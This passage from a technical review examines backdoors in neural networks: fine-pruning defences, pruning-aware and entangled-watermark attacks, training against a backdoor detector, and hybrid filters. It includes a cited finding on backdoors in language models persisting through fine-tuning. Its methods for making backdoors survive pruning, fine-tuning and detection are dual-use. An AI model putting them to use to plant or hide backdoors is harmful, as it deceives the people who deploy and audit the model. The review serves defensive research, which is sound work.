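Each of the seven ways to remove one or more of the three neurons leaves a network that gives the same answer to every clean input, with a clean accuracy of 50%. The backdoor therefore isn't separable in this network. But a network with three neurons has no redundancy, so this result is weak evidence of how often backdoors are inseparable in a layer of several hundred.

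The result also depends on removing neurons by setting them to zero. If the defender instead fixes $R(x_2 + 2)$ at its clean average of 2.5, the clean sum is $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5$, clean accuracy is 87.5%, and the trigger fails. If the other weights can also change, the network can compute $R(x_1) + R(x_2) - 1$, which classifies every clean input correctly and predicts 0 when $x_2 = -1$. Jia and colleagues trained a copy of their network using only clean inputs, labeled with the original's outputs. The copy computed almost the right sum and lost the response to the trigger, since the clean data contained no information about it.

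### Fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues proposed fine-pruning as a defense against the pruning-aware attack. The defender prunes the least active neurons and then fine-tunes the network, briefly retraining it on clean data, which also changes the weights.

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a ReLU neuron with output $a$, inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_j$, the gradient on one example is

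$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\; \mathbb{1}[w \cdot x + b > 0]\; x_j$$

The middle factor is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, so fine-tuning on clean data doesn't change the weights of a backdoor neuron that is silent on all of that data. Pruning can remove such a neuron, however. If a backdoor neuron does fire on clean data, it survives pruning, but fine-tuning can change its weights and overwrite the backdoor. Liu and colleagues argue that combining pruning with fine-tuning therefore defends against backdoors in both kinds of neuron.

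They compared fine-pruning with fine-tuning alone. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in percent.

| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
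| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it stopped or nearly stopped the attacks on face and speech recognition. Fine-tuning took minutes on the networks tested, while training a large network from scratch can take days.

Liu and colleagues then treated the choice of attack and defense as a game. The defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus attack success, both as fractions, and whatever the defender gains the attacker loses. These are the payoffs on speech:

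| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

The defender does better with fine-pruning against either attack. For traffic signs, the same calculation gives fine-pruning 0.585 against the ordinary attack and 0.508 against the pruning-aware attack, while fine-tuning gets −0.064 and 0.453. On faces the two defenses are practically tied. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who expects only fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. Their results support this for traffic signs, but on speech the pruning-aware attack works better, leaving the defender with 0.468 instead of 0.555.

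*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) later tested fine-tuning and fine-pruning against a wider set of ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 5% of the clean training data. Average attack success fell from 95.7% to 38.8% with fine-tuning and to 21.7% with fine-pruning. Which defense worked better depended on the attack. Against Blended, an attack whose trigger is a faint image laid over the whole picture, the success rate was 82.2% after fine-tuning and 8.3% after fine-pruning. Against one clean-label attack, it was 10.8% after fine-tuning and 78.7% after fine-pruning.

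### Testing the gradient explanation

If Liu and colleagues' explanation is right, fine-tuning alone should do little against an ordinary backdoor and much more against a pruning-aware one. Only the traffic-sign results fit this prediction. In face recognition, fine-tuning removed the ordinary backdoor as completely as the pruning-aware one, and in speech recognition it worked slightly better against the ordinary backdoor.

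Even the traffic-sign results have another possible explanation. The pruning-aware attack left that network less accurate on clean signs, and fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 0.8 points after the ordinary attack. With more clean errors to correct, fine-tuning probably changed the weights more, regardless of which neurons carried the backdoor.

The speech results are also hard to explain if pruning removed only decoys. Fine-tuning alone left the pruning-aware attack with 52% success, but pruning before fine-tuning reduced that to zero. Removing decoys should have made no difference, because a neuron that is inactive on every input affects no prediction and receives no gradient. Most likely, pruning also removed some active neurons, since the defender stops pruning only when clean accuracy drops.

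The traffic-sign attack also kept a 36.6% success rate after fine-pruning, so the network read only about 55% of triggered signs correctly. That success rate is far above the roughly 9% that stickers alone caused in *BadNets*, so much of it probably came from the backdoor. Fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor even though it could change the neurons involved.

The gradient formula shows how this can happen. The middle factor is nonzero for an active neuron, but the gradient also depends on $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial a$, which measures how much a change in the neuron's output would affect the loss on clean inputs. This factor is close to zero if the network already classifies those inputs correctly and confidently. Otherwise, the resulting weight update improves clean predictions, which may or may not disturb the backdoor.

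Jia and colleagues' toy network can be repaired by lowering the weight on $R(x_2)$ from 2 to 1, raising the weight on $R(x_2 + 2)$ from −1 to 0, and lowering the constant from 1 to −1. This removes the backdoor without changing the output on any clean input. The clean loss is constant along the path from the old weights to the new ones, so its gradient has no component in that direction, even though all three neurons are active on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data might still weaken the trigger as a side effect of other changes.

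Zhu and colleagues planted the Blended backdoor in their classifier, began fine-tuning it, and recorded the size of the gradient for each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer on one batch of 256 clean images. They then sorted the neurons by trigger-activated change. All the gradients were very small, with no marked difference between the neurons the trigger affected most and those it affected least. If backdoor neurons were inactive on clean data, the most affected neurons should have had gradients near zero and the others larger ones. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the network had already fitted the clean data, so fine-tuning barely changed it. This measurement covers only one attack and one batch, but their explanation accounts for fine-tuning's failure there better than dormant neurons do.

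*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean and backdoor losses during fine-tuning and reached a similar conclusion. Networks often stayed in a region of weights where the backdoor loss was low, because fine-tuning lowers only the clean loss. Moving the weights away from their starting values helped remove backdoors without reducing clean performance. The gradient's direction matters as well as its size. In language models, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that a backdoor kept 100% success after clean fine-tuning when its gradients pointed in roughly the same direction as the clean task's, and that success fell to 70% when they were less aligned.

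### When sharing protects the backdoor

According to Liu and colleagues, a backdoor that shares neurons with the clean task is vulnerable to fine-tuning. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 at rates from 0.5% to 20% and tried two defenses, fine-tuning the whole network and retraining only its final layer. Both worked at high poisoning rates and failed at low ones. With a patch trigger in 1% of the training images, the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after full fine-tuning and 100% of the time after retraining the final layer.

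Min and colleagues then plotted the features that reach the final layer, using the Blended attack. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, but at 1% they were mixed with clean images of the target class. They concluded that entanglement between clean and backdoor features makes fine-tuning fail. Their evidence concerns whole representations rather than individual neurons, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that mixing the two tasks makes a backdoor easier to overwrite.

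Their success at high poisoning rates also counts against the dormant-neuron premise. Retraining only the final layer cut attack success below 5%. The gradient for each weight in that layer is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so if a feature were zero on every clean image, retraining would leave its weights unchanged and it would still activate the target class. Unless something else shrank those weights, such as a penalty on large weights, the features carrying the backdoor must have been active on some clean images.

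This may help explain why fine-tuning alone was enough against the face backdoor. The trigger was in about 14% of those training images, a rate at which Min and colleagues found fine-tuning effective. Zhu and colleagues also used fine-tuning alone to reduce an ordinary patch backdoor's success rate from 93.8% to 1.7%. But the poisoning rate can't be the only reason, because half of the traffic-sign images had the trigger and fine-tuning barely affected that backdoor.

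*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues, contrary to Liu and colleagues, that carefully designed fine-tuning can remove backdoors without pruning. The fine-tuning method matters, since most of these results come from ordinary fine-tuning with standard settings.

### Evading both halves of fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might find backdoored weights near a minimum of the clean loss, so that fine-tuning would settle there without removing the backdoor. They couldn't rule this out, and suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning.

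In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) first train a backdoored network so that small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss. They then simulate the defense by fine-tuning the network on clean data at a low learning rate, with a penalty for forgetting the backdoor. To test the result, they measured attack success at points on a straight line between the weights before and after a defender's fine-tuning. Attack success fell to nearly zero along the line for an ordinary patch backdoor but stayed high for the backdoor trained this way, and the latter's gradients remained small during fine-tuning.

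An attacker can also use active neurons in some layers and inactive ones in others. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) build backdoors by editing the weights of a trained network. In the convolutional layers they avoid filters with low activity on clean inputs, so pruning by activity tends to miss the backdoor. In the fully connected layers they set biases so that the backdoor neurons are nearly inactive on clean data, which protects their weights from fine-tuning. Fine-pruning removes neurons only from the last convolutional layer, so it leaves these inactive neurons in place. The argument that a backdoor cannot escape both pruning and fine-tuning therefore holds only if the defender prunes every layer that could contain the backdoor.

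Hong and colleagues' backdoors still succeeded between 81% and 96% of the time after fine-pruning that lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision transformer, an image network that doesn't rely on convolutional layers. The defender ranked hidden neurons across all of the network's 12 blocks but could remove only 3.5% of them before clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Fine-tuning then restored clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time. *DF-LoGiT* attributes the attack's survival to a backdoor pathway that doesn't run through the least active neurons. The defender could also remove a much smaller share of neurons than in the convolutional networks of 2018, where deleting more than two thirds of a layer did little harm to clean accuracy.

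### From possible to usual

The pruning-aware attack shows that a backdoor and a clean task can run on the same small set of active neurons, but not that they usually do. Liu and colleagues got this result by removing dormant neurons before the network learned the backdoor. When they trained the same kinds of network on poisoned data in the ordinary way, pruning the neurons least active on clean inputs greatly weakened all three backdoors. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's dataset can't prune the network first. An attacker with full access to the weights can, but doesn't need to make the backdoor share neurons with the clean task. In *Lazare, veni foras*, rewriting seven dormant neurons out of more than 12,000 was enough to create a backdoor that worked at least 98.8% of the time.

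Hong and colleagues also fine-pruned networks with backdoors from plain data poisoning, which gives a hint about ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, those backdoors had success rates of 93% to 98% after fine-pruning, higher than the handcrafted backdoors that were designed to avoid inactive filters. On pictures of house numbers, the rates were 69% and 80%. Nobody had designed the data-poisoning backdoors to survive pruning, so either they used neurons that were active on clean images or they didn't depend on the pruned layer.

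## Training losses that make triggers and clean data use the same neurons

In their pruning-aware attack, Liu and colleagues pushed a backdoor into active neurons by removing the others before training the network on the trigger. An attacker can also keep every neuron and change the training objective, adding a term that lowers the loss when the network processes triggered and clean inputs similarly. The most detailed work on this approach comes from researchers who wanted a hard-to-remove backdoor for a legitimate reason, to prove who owned the network.

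The backdoor in this case is a watermark. A thief who can't access a network's weights can still copy it by sending it inputs and training on its outputs, which Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, calls model extraction. Jia and colleagues showed with their toy network that a copy trained only on clean inputs can lose the watermark.

### Different neurons for digits and triggers

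Jia and colleagues suspected that copies of a network lose its watermark because the original network learns the watermark separately from its main task. To check, they used the ordinary training objective to train a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on handwritten digits, with a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in a corner as the trigger. They recorded how often each neuron fired and found that triggered digits activated different neurons from clean digits, and fewer of them. They think this is because spotting a square is easier than reading a digit. They found the same pattern in a network with two convolutional layers.

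This is a useful control because it shows what ordinary training did without the added loss term. But the results are maps in which lighter squares mark neurons that fire more often, with no figures for the overlap, and nobody deleted the neurons to test their effect. A neuron that fires mostly on triggered digits may still fire on some clean ones, so the maps are better evidence that triggers use separate neurons than that those neurons are dormant on clean data. The same is true of the early measurements in *Neural Cleanse*.

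### The soft nearest neighbor loss

To make the network treat the two kinds of input alike, Jia and colleagues needed a number that says how thoroughly two groups of points are mixed. They took it from Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*. Each point $x_i$ is a layer's activations for one input, and $y_i$ is the group that input belongs to. Imagine picking a random neighbor for $x_i$ from the other points in a batch of $b$ inputs, with closer points more likely. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbor comes from the same group, averaged over the batch:

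$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. Suppose a point has one neighbor from its own group at a squared distance of 1, and two from the other group at a squared distance of 4. At $T = 1$, the probability of picking its own group is 0.91, and the point contributes 0.09 to the average. If we swap the two distances, the probability drops to 0.02 and the contribution rises to 3.72. The loss is therefore low when the groups are apart and high when they are mixed. With the original distances, raising $T$ to 10 increases the contribution from 0.09 to 0.91, because distant points then count almost as much as near ones.

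Frosst and colleagues avoid choosing a temperature by taking the lowest loss over all temperatures, which also limits how high the loss can be. At a very high temperature every neighbor is about equally likely, so with two large groups of equal size the loss is close to $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The lowest loss therefore can't be much higher than that.

Frosst and colleagues used the loss to study ordinary classes, not triggers. In the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the classes separated quickly at the start of training and then became more mixed again in every layer but the last. The researchers think the earlier layers were learning features that several classes share, even though nothing in the training encouraged this. Encouraging more mixing slightly improved accuracy, for example from 98.82% to 99.16% on handwritten digits. Getting a trigger to share features with clean data is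 harder, since a white square has little in common with a digit.

### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues subtract the soft nearest neighbor loss from the ordinary classification loss, the cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \kappa \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)}, X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\, Y',\, T^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $X_w^{(l)}$ contains the activations of layer $l$ for triggered inputs, $X_{c_T}^{(l)}$ contains those for clean inputs from the target class, and $Y'$ labels which group each input is in. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so it raises the subtracted term and mixes the two groups' activations, with $\kappa$ setting the strength of this effect. Training alternates between several batches of ordinary data with $\kappa = 0$ and one batch of triggered and target-class inputs with $\kappa > 0$.

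The added term uses clean inputs only from the target class. The network should give these and the triggered inputs the same label, so it can still classify both when the term pushes them together. If the term instead pushed triggered 1s and clean 1s together, the last hidden layer would still have to keep them apart to give them different labels. Any neurons the trigger comes to share this way are therefore ones the target class uses, and the other classes may not depend on them.

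To support the added soft nearest neighbor loss, Jia and colleagues also put the trigger where that loss was most sensitive to the image, and they could adjust the triggered images further to make mixing easier. For some networks, they took the watermark inputs from a different dataset, such as handwritten digits for a network that classifies clothing.

### How similar the activations became

With the added loss, the activation maps for triggered and clean inputs looked much more alike. In the convolutional network, the similarity grew in deeper layers. When Jia and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer in two dimensions, inputs with an ordinary watermark formed their own cluster, while those with an entangled watermark overlapped with clean inputs from the target class.

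Their third check was centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for the similarity of two sets of activations. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. The simplest version of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues found that CKA between watermarked and clean data was higher with the added loss than at $\kappa = 0$.

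But CKA is weak evidence about individual neurons. Suppose a trigger raises one otherwise silent neuron by 10 on every image and changes nothing else. Subtracting the averages removes that constant rise, so the score between the images and their triggered copies is exactly 1, even though only the backdoor uses that neuron. The score also stays the same if we reorder the neurons in one table. If clean inputs used 16 neurons and triggered inputs used 16 others in the same pattern, CKA would again be 1. The activation maps come without numbers, but they are more direct evidence of whether the same neurons fire.

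### Pruning a stolen copy

Jia and colleagues extracted networks with ordinary watermarks and networks with entangled ones. To extract a network, they relabeled its training inputs with its own outputs and trained a copy on them, using only the ordinary loss. The success rates below are the share of watermark inputs that the copy assigns to the target class, minus the share that a network with no watermark assigns to it.

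| Network | Change in original's clean accuracy from entangling (points) | Ordinary watermark, success in copy (%) | Entangled watermark, success in copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −0.12 | 0.3 | 65.7 |
| Clothing | −0.17 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Spoken words | −0.61 | 3.6 | 41.7 |
| Clothing, ResNet | −3.31 | 5.7 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | −0.41 | 7.8 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | −0.26 | 8.3 | 21.6 |

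The watermark's survival in the copy is evidence that triggers and clean data share neurons. The copy's training data contained no triggers, and clean data can't train neurons it doesn't activate, so the copy's response to the watermark must come mainly from neurons that clean inputs trained.

Jia and colleagues then pruned stolen copies of two networks, removing the neurons that clean inputs activated least often. Watermark success fell below 20% only after clean accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points. Fine-pruning, which also retrains the remaining neurons, weakened the watermark with less loss of accuracy. With half of the neurons removed, the watermark still worked about 20% of the time, and further pruning began to reduce accuracy.

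Both tests used a copy trained on the watermarked network's answers, not the network itself. The original was trained on triggers and might have had dedicated trigger neurons that the copy lacked, so it might have reacted differently to pruning. The labels for retraining also came from the watermarked network. Jia and colleagues point out that these labels carry information about the watermark even when the inputs are clean, so retraining may have taught the copy some of the behavior it was supposed to erase. Liu and colleagues' version of fine-pruning retrains on clean data with correct labels.

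A 20% success rate is also a low threshold. An owner only has to show that a network behaves differently from one without the watermark, and Jia and colleagues calculate that this takes fewer than 100 queries at a success rate of 18.7%. A backdoor that works one time in five would be much less useful to an attacker. Copies of the digit, clothing and speech networks without residual connections started with success rates of 42% to 66%, so if the fine-pruned copies were among these, fine-pruning removed at least half of the watermark's effect.

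An ordinary watermark wasn't a useful comparison either, because so little of it survived copying that pruning had almost nothing to remove, so the pruning test can't show how much of the resistance came from the added loss. In a more informative experiment, Jia and colleagues considered a thief who knows the trigger and every setting except which class the watermark inputs come from and which class is the target. The thief guesses the pair and trains the copy with a negative $\kappa$, which pushes the two groups apart. A correct guess cut watermark success from 48.8% to 6.3% on clothing and from 41.6% to 0.1% on digits, while wrong guesses left it at 22.8% and 30.1%, respectively. The larger drop after correct guesses links the watermark's survival to the mixing, although the drop after wrong guesses suggests that separating other pairs of classes also disturbs the watermark.

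### The cost in accuracy and the problem with ResNets

Entangling lowered clean accuracy by 0.81 points on average. The largest drop was about 3 points, for the ResNet that classified clothing, and the average for the other five networks was 0.31. The drop grows with $\kappa$. At values around 10, accuracy was close to that of a network without a watermark, and the watermark succeeded about 40% of the time. Much larger values raised the success rate to nearly 100% but lowered accuracy significantly.

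Entangling triggers with clean data is difficult in ResNets because each block adds its input to the result it computes. If a trigger makes two inputs differ early in the network, the difference passes directly to later layers, and a block can remove it only by computing something that cancels it. Jia and colleagues could entangle their usual watermarks in deep convolutional networks but not in comparable ResNets, so they turned to watermark inputs from other datasets. On CIFAR-10, even the original network gave the intended answer to only 25.7% of entangled watermark inputs and 19.9% of ordinary watermark inputs. Because the backdoor barely worked in the original network, its survival is weak evidence about whether triggers and clean data share neurons.

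Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, later tested entangled watermarks alongside ten other schemes. Unlike Jia and colleagues, they also pruned and retrained the watermarked networks directly. They counted a watermark as removed if its success rate fell below a threshold based on unmarked networks and accuracy dropped by no more than 5 points. On CIFAR-10, attacks that alter the weights, such as fine-pruning, removed every watermark, including the entangled one. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, only the entangled watermark withstood those attacks, and removing it by other means lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Entangling made removal harder on ImageNet, but the networks kept most of their accuracy after removal on both datasets.

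### Pulling triggered images toward the target class

Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, made the comparison that is missing from the watermark experiments, pruning one network trained with an entanglement term and another trained without it. Their attacker controls the training process. A second network generates a separate trigger for each image and changes no pixel by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can't see. The entanglement term is

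$$L_{etg} = (f_{benign} - f_{malicious})^2$$

where $f_{malicious}$ is the feature vector of a triggered image and $f_{benign}$ is the average feature vector of clean images from the target class. The total loss is

$$L_{tot} = L_{cls} + \alpha L_{etg} + \beta L_{num}$$

The first part, $L_{cls}$, penalizes predictions that differ from the correct labels for clean images and the attacker's labels for triggered ones, and $L_{num}$ counts the changed pixels. Zhong and colleagues normally set $\alpha$ to 0.3. Their term pulls all triggered images toward a single point, whereas the soft nearest neighbor loss only mixes them with clean images.

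Zhong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on German traffic signs and on celebrity faces, then pruned the neurons in the second-to-last layer that were dormant on clean inputs. For the faces, they repeated the attack without the entanglement term ($\alpha = 0$). Pruning 504 neurons from that network lowered clean accuracy by about 3% and cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 23.46%. They report that with the entanglement term, pruning couldn't weaken the backdoor without also lowering clean accuracy, and that raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 or 1 gave similar results. They show these results only as curves, without figures to compare with the 3% and the 23.46%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

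The figure of 504 also complicates the result for the network without the term. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 normally has 512 neurons, so removing 504 would leave eight. The face task had eight classes, made by combining three yes-or-no attributes such as whether the person is smiling. Eight very active neurons could apparently do most of the clean classification, and the backdoor relied on neurons outside those eight. This is good evidence that the backdoor and clean features were separable, but the backdoor neurons needn't have been dormant, only less active than the top eight.

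The comparison is also hard to interpret because the entanglement term may change the triggers as well as the classifier. The generator and classifier train together on the total loss, so the generator could learn to make triggers that already resemble features of the target class, and these would be harder to separate in any network. The entanglement term seems to have had little effect on clean accuracy. On faces, clean accuracy was 79.2% with the full attack, 79.1% with an ordinary patch backdoor and 79.7% with no backdoor.

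### Training against a detector

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri don't choose a measure of distance in advance. They train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell triggered inputs from clean ones using the activations of one hidden layer. The classifier then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)), B(x)\big)$$

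Here $H(x)$ is the hidden layer's activations, $D$ is the discriminator, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's loss. $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones. The classifier's total loss falls when it gives the outputs the attacker wants and when its activations make it harder for the discriminator to tell triggered inputs from clean ones.

The trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in 5% of the training images. Tan and Shokri pruned neurons according to how much their average activation differed between clean and triggered images, using the real trigger instead of a reconstructed one. In a VGG network (a convolutional design without residual connections) trained on CIFAR-10, this removed an ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. After training against the discriminator, fully removing the backdoor cut accuracy to 20%, when random guessing gives 10%. The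 attacker needed 1,000 passes through the data to make the backdoor this hard to remove, compared with 30 to evade two defenses that look for poisoned images in the training set.

The pruning order isn't based on dormancy, so the experiment doesn't test the dormant-neuron premise. It also doesn't clearly establish whether the backdoor shares neurons with clean features. The backdoor may have come to depend on neurons that clean accuracy also needs. But training against the discriminator also shrinks the differences the defender uses to rank neurons, and a defender with a poor ranking will remove clean neurons by mistake even if the backdoor uses separate ones.

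Tan and Shokri's other attack, which made pruning remove clean neurons from a traffic-sign network, shows that an attack can evade a pruning rule without making triggers and clean data share neurons. Tan and Shokri first ran the rule on an ordinary backdoored network to find its backdoor neurons. They then retrained the network to shrink those neurons' activations to one hundred-thousandth of their former size, while the rest stayed about the same. This makes the difference between a backdoor neuron's clean and triggered averages tiny, so the rule prunes it late. But its clean average shrinks by the same factor. A backdoor neuron that used to average 2.4 on clean inputs would now average 0.000024, and a defender who pruned by clean activity would delete it among the first. The attack makes backdoor neurons nearly dormant, which is the opposite of what the pruning-aware attack does.

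### What ordinary training does without the added loss

In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison of training with and without such a loss. They picked ten neurons that respond consistently to clean images of the target class, then added a loss that makes triggered images activate those neurons in the same way. Across eight attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, the added loss raised average attack success after fine-pruning from 43.1% to 78.8%. Clean accuracy was between 90% and 91% in both cases.

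Sharing may not explain all of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues also tried ten randomly chosen neurons in place of the ones that matter to clean images, and still got about 60% of the improvement in their overall score for how well attacks survive eight defenses. The added loss also barely raised attack success against two pruning rules that don't rank neurons by clean activity. Grond, an attack covered later, deals with such rules by spreading the backdoor across many neurons.

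The comparisons do support the narrower conclusion that the attacker or owner deliberately produced the sharing in these networks. Ordinary training of the 32-neuron digit network, the face classifier and the VGG network on CIFAR-10 produced a backdoor that either used visibly different neurons from clean data or could be removed with little loss of clean accuracy. Adding a term to the loss changed that in all three.

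But ordinary training doesn't always produce a backdoor that is easy to prune. Tan and Shokri started with four poisoned networks trained with an ordinary loss, and their pruning rule failed on two of them. In the VGG network for traffic signs, pruning reduced clean accuracy to below 40% before it removed the backdoor. Tan and Shokri left both networks out of their pruning comparison, so the contrast they report comes only from networks they kept because pruning worked on them. All four networks were trained with the same white square in the same share of images, so the trigger alone doesn't determine whether pruning works.

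Zhao and colleagues' results without the added loss suggest the same conclusion. The ordinary Blended backdoor kept a 91.4% success rate after fine-pruning in their network, although Zhu and colleagues had reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack to 8.3% in theirs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) attributes pruning's failure to shared neurons even in networks trained without an entangling loss. However, these were spiking networks, which pass signals as brief pulses, and the poisoning was clean-label. Confirming that explanation would require measuring what each neuron contributes to clean predictions and to the backdoor.

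## Filters that serve both tasks in ordinarily poisoned networks

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning*, Li and colleagues removed filters one at a time from ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor and recorded how the clean and backdoor losses changed. Some filters seemed to help with both the clean task and the backdoor task, even though none of the six attacks adds a loss that pushes triggers and clean data onto the same neurons.

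### Four kinds of filter

The networks classified CIFAR-10 images, and by default 10% of the training images carried a trigger. BadNets adds a small patch, and Trojan adds a patch designed to activate particular neurons. Blend overlays a faint picture on the whole image. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and the sixth attack is clean-label. The backdoors worked at least 98.8% of the time, and clean accuracy was between 91.6% and 94.6%.

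For each network, Li and colleagues plotted filters from shallow and deep layers by their clean loss change (CLC) and backdoor loss change (BLC). They then proposed sorting filters into four kinds:

| Kind of filter | Clean loss after removal | Backdoor loss after removal | What pruning it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | About the same | Rises | Weakens the backdoor at little cost |
| Clean | Rises | About the same | Lowers clean accuracy for nothing |
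| Hybrid | Rises | Rises | Weakens the backdoor and lowers clean accuracy |
| Redundant | About the same | About the same | Very little |

Two thresholds, $\tau$ and $\epsilon$, set how large a change in loss must be to count. Both are at least zero, but the paper doesn't give their values or specify which applies to which loss. The values can change how a filter is classified. Suppose that removing a filter raises the clean loss by 0.004 and the backdoor loss by 0.02. The filter is hybrid if both thresholds are zero, a backdoor filter if both are 0.01, and redundant if both are 0.05.

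Hybrid filters appeared in both shallow and deep layers. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many there were, or their share for any attack or layer, so the paper doesn't establish how common they are. The appendix notes only that some hybrid filters, for example in the first convolutional layer, may be critical to clean accuracy.

Sharing in the first layer is unsurprising, because filters there typically respond to edges and colors, and a network has to detect a trigger's edges and colors before it can recognize the trigger. Hybrid filters in deep layers are more interesting, because the network could have processed the trigger separately by that point.

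### Noise, constants and redundancy

Most filters in a large network matter little on their own. If removing a filter has no real effect on either task, each measured change will still fall slightly above or below zero by chance. If both thresholds are zero and the two errors are independent, a quarter of these filters would count as hybrid. Higher thresholds would exclude them, but the paper reports no error bars or repeated runs that would show how high the thresholds need to be.

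Even a real rise in loss may not change any predictions. If removing a filter lowers the network's confidence in the attacker's label from 99.9% to 99%, the backdoor loss rises by 0.009 and the attack still works every time. When Li and colleagues use the CLC to detect whether a network has a backdoor, they take its absolute value, because the signed value doesn't capture how uncertain predictions become after a removal. The same concern applies to sorting filters by sign.

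Some filters may also have counted as hybrids only because of how the paper removed them. ResNet-18 follows each convolution with batch normalization, which subtracts a stored average from the filter's output and divides the result by a stored standard deviation. The paper describes removal as setting the filter's weights to zero. If the normalization kept running, the channel would still output a constant. With a stored average of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and ignoring a learned scale and shift, an output of zero becomes (0 + 1.2)/0.5 = 2.4 at every position in every image. This constant could disrupt the processing of both clean and triggered images, even if neither task needed the filter.

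On the other hand, removing filters one at a time can undercount shared filters when other filters can substitute for them. A shared filter looks redundant if both tasks have a substitute for it, and looks like a pure backdoor filter if only the clean task has one. The plots could therefore overstate or understate how many filters the tasks share.

Li and colleagues assume that no single weight serves both tasks, so they interpret a hybrid filter as a bundle of clean weights and backdoor weights. Their experiment can't test this assumption because they removed only whole filters. The assumption is also hard to believe for the first layer. In the version of ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR-10, a first-layer filter has only 27 weights, and each one multiplies color values from every image, with or without a trigger.

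A backdoor can be separated from the clean task even in a network with hybrid filters. Li and colleagues pruned about 30 filters from each network, which cut the success rate of all six attacks to below 4% and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. Either the backdoors didn't need most of their hybrid filters, or the networks could lose the pruned ones with little effect on clean accuracy.

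Separating the tasks was harder when the attacker poisoned fewer images. With the patch trigger in 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. With the trigger in 250 images, pruning lowered it by 6.6 points, and the attack still succeeded 10.4% of the time. Li and colleagues think backdoor neurons blend in better with clean ones at low poisoning rates, which agrees with the mixed features that Min and colleagues found at a rate of 1%. But the pruning method may instead be worse at finding the right filters when the backdoor is weaker.

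### Overlap with target-class features

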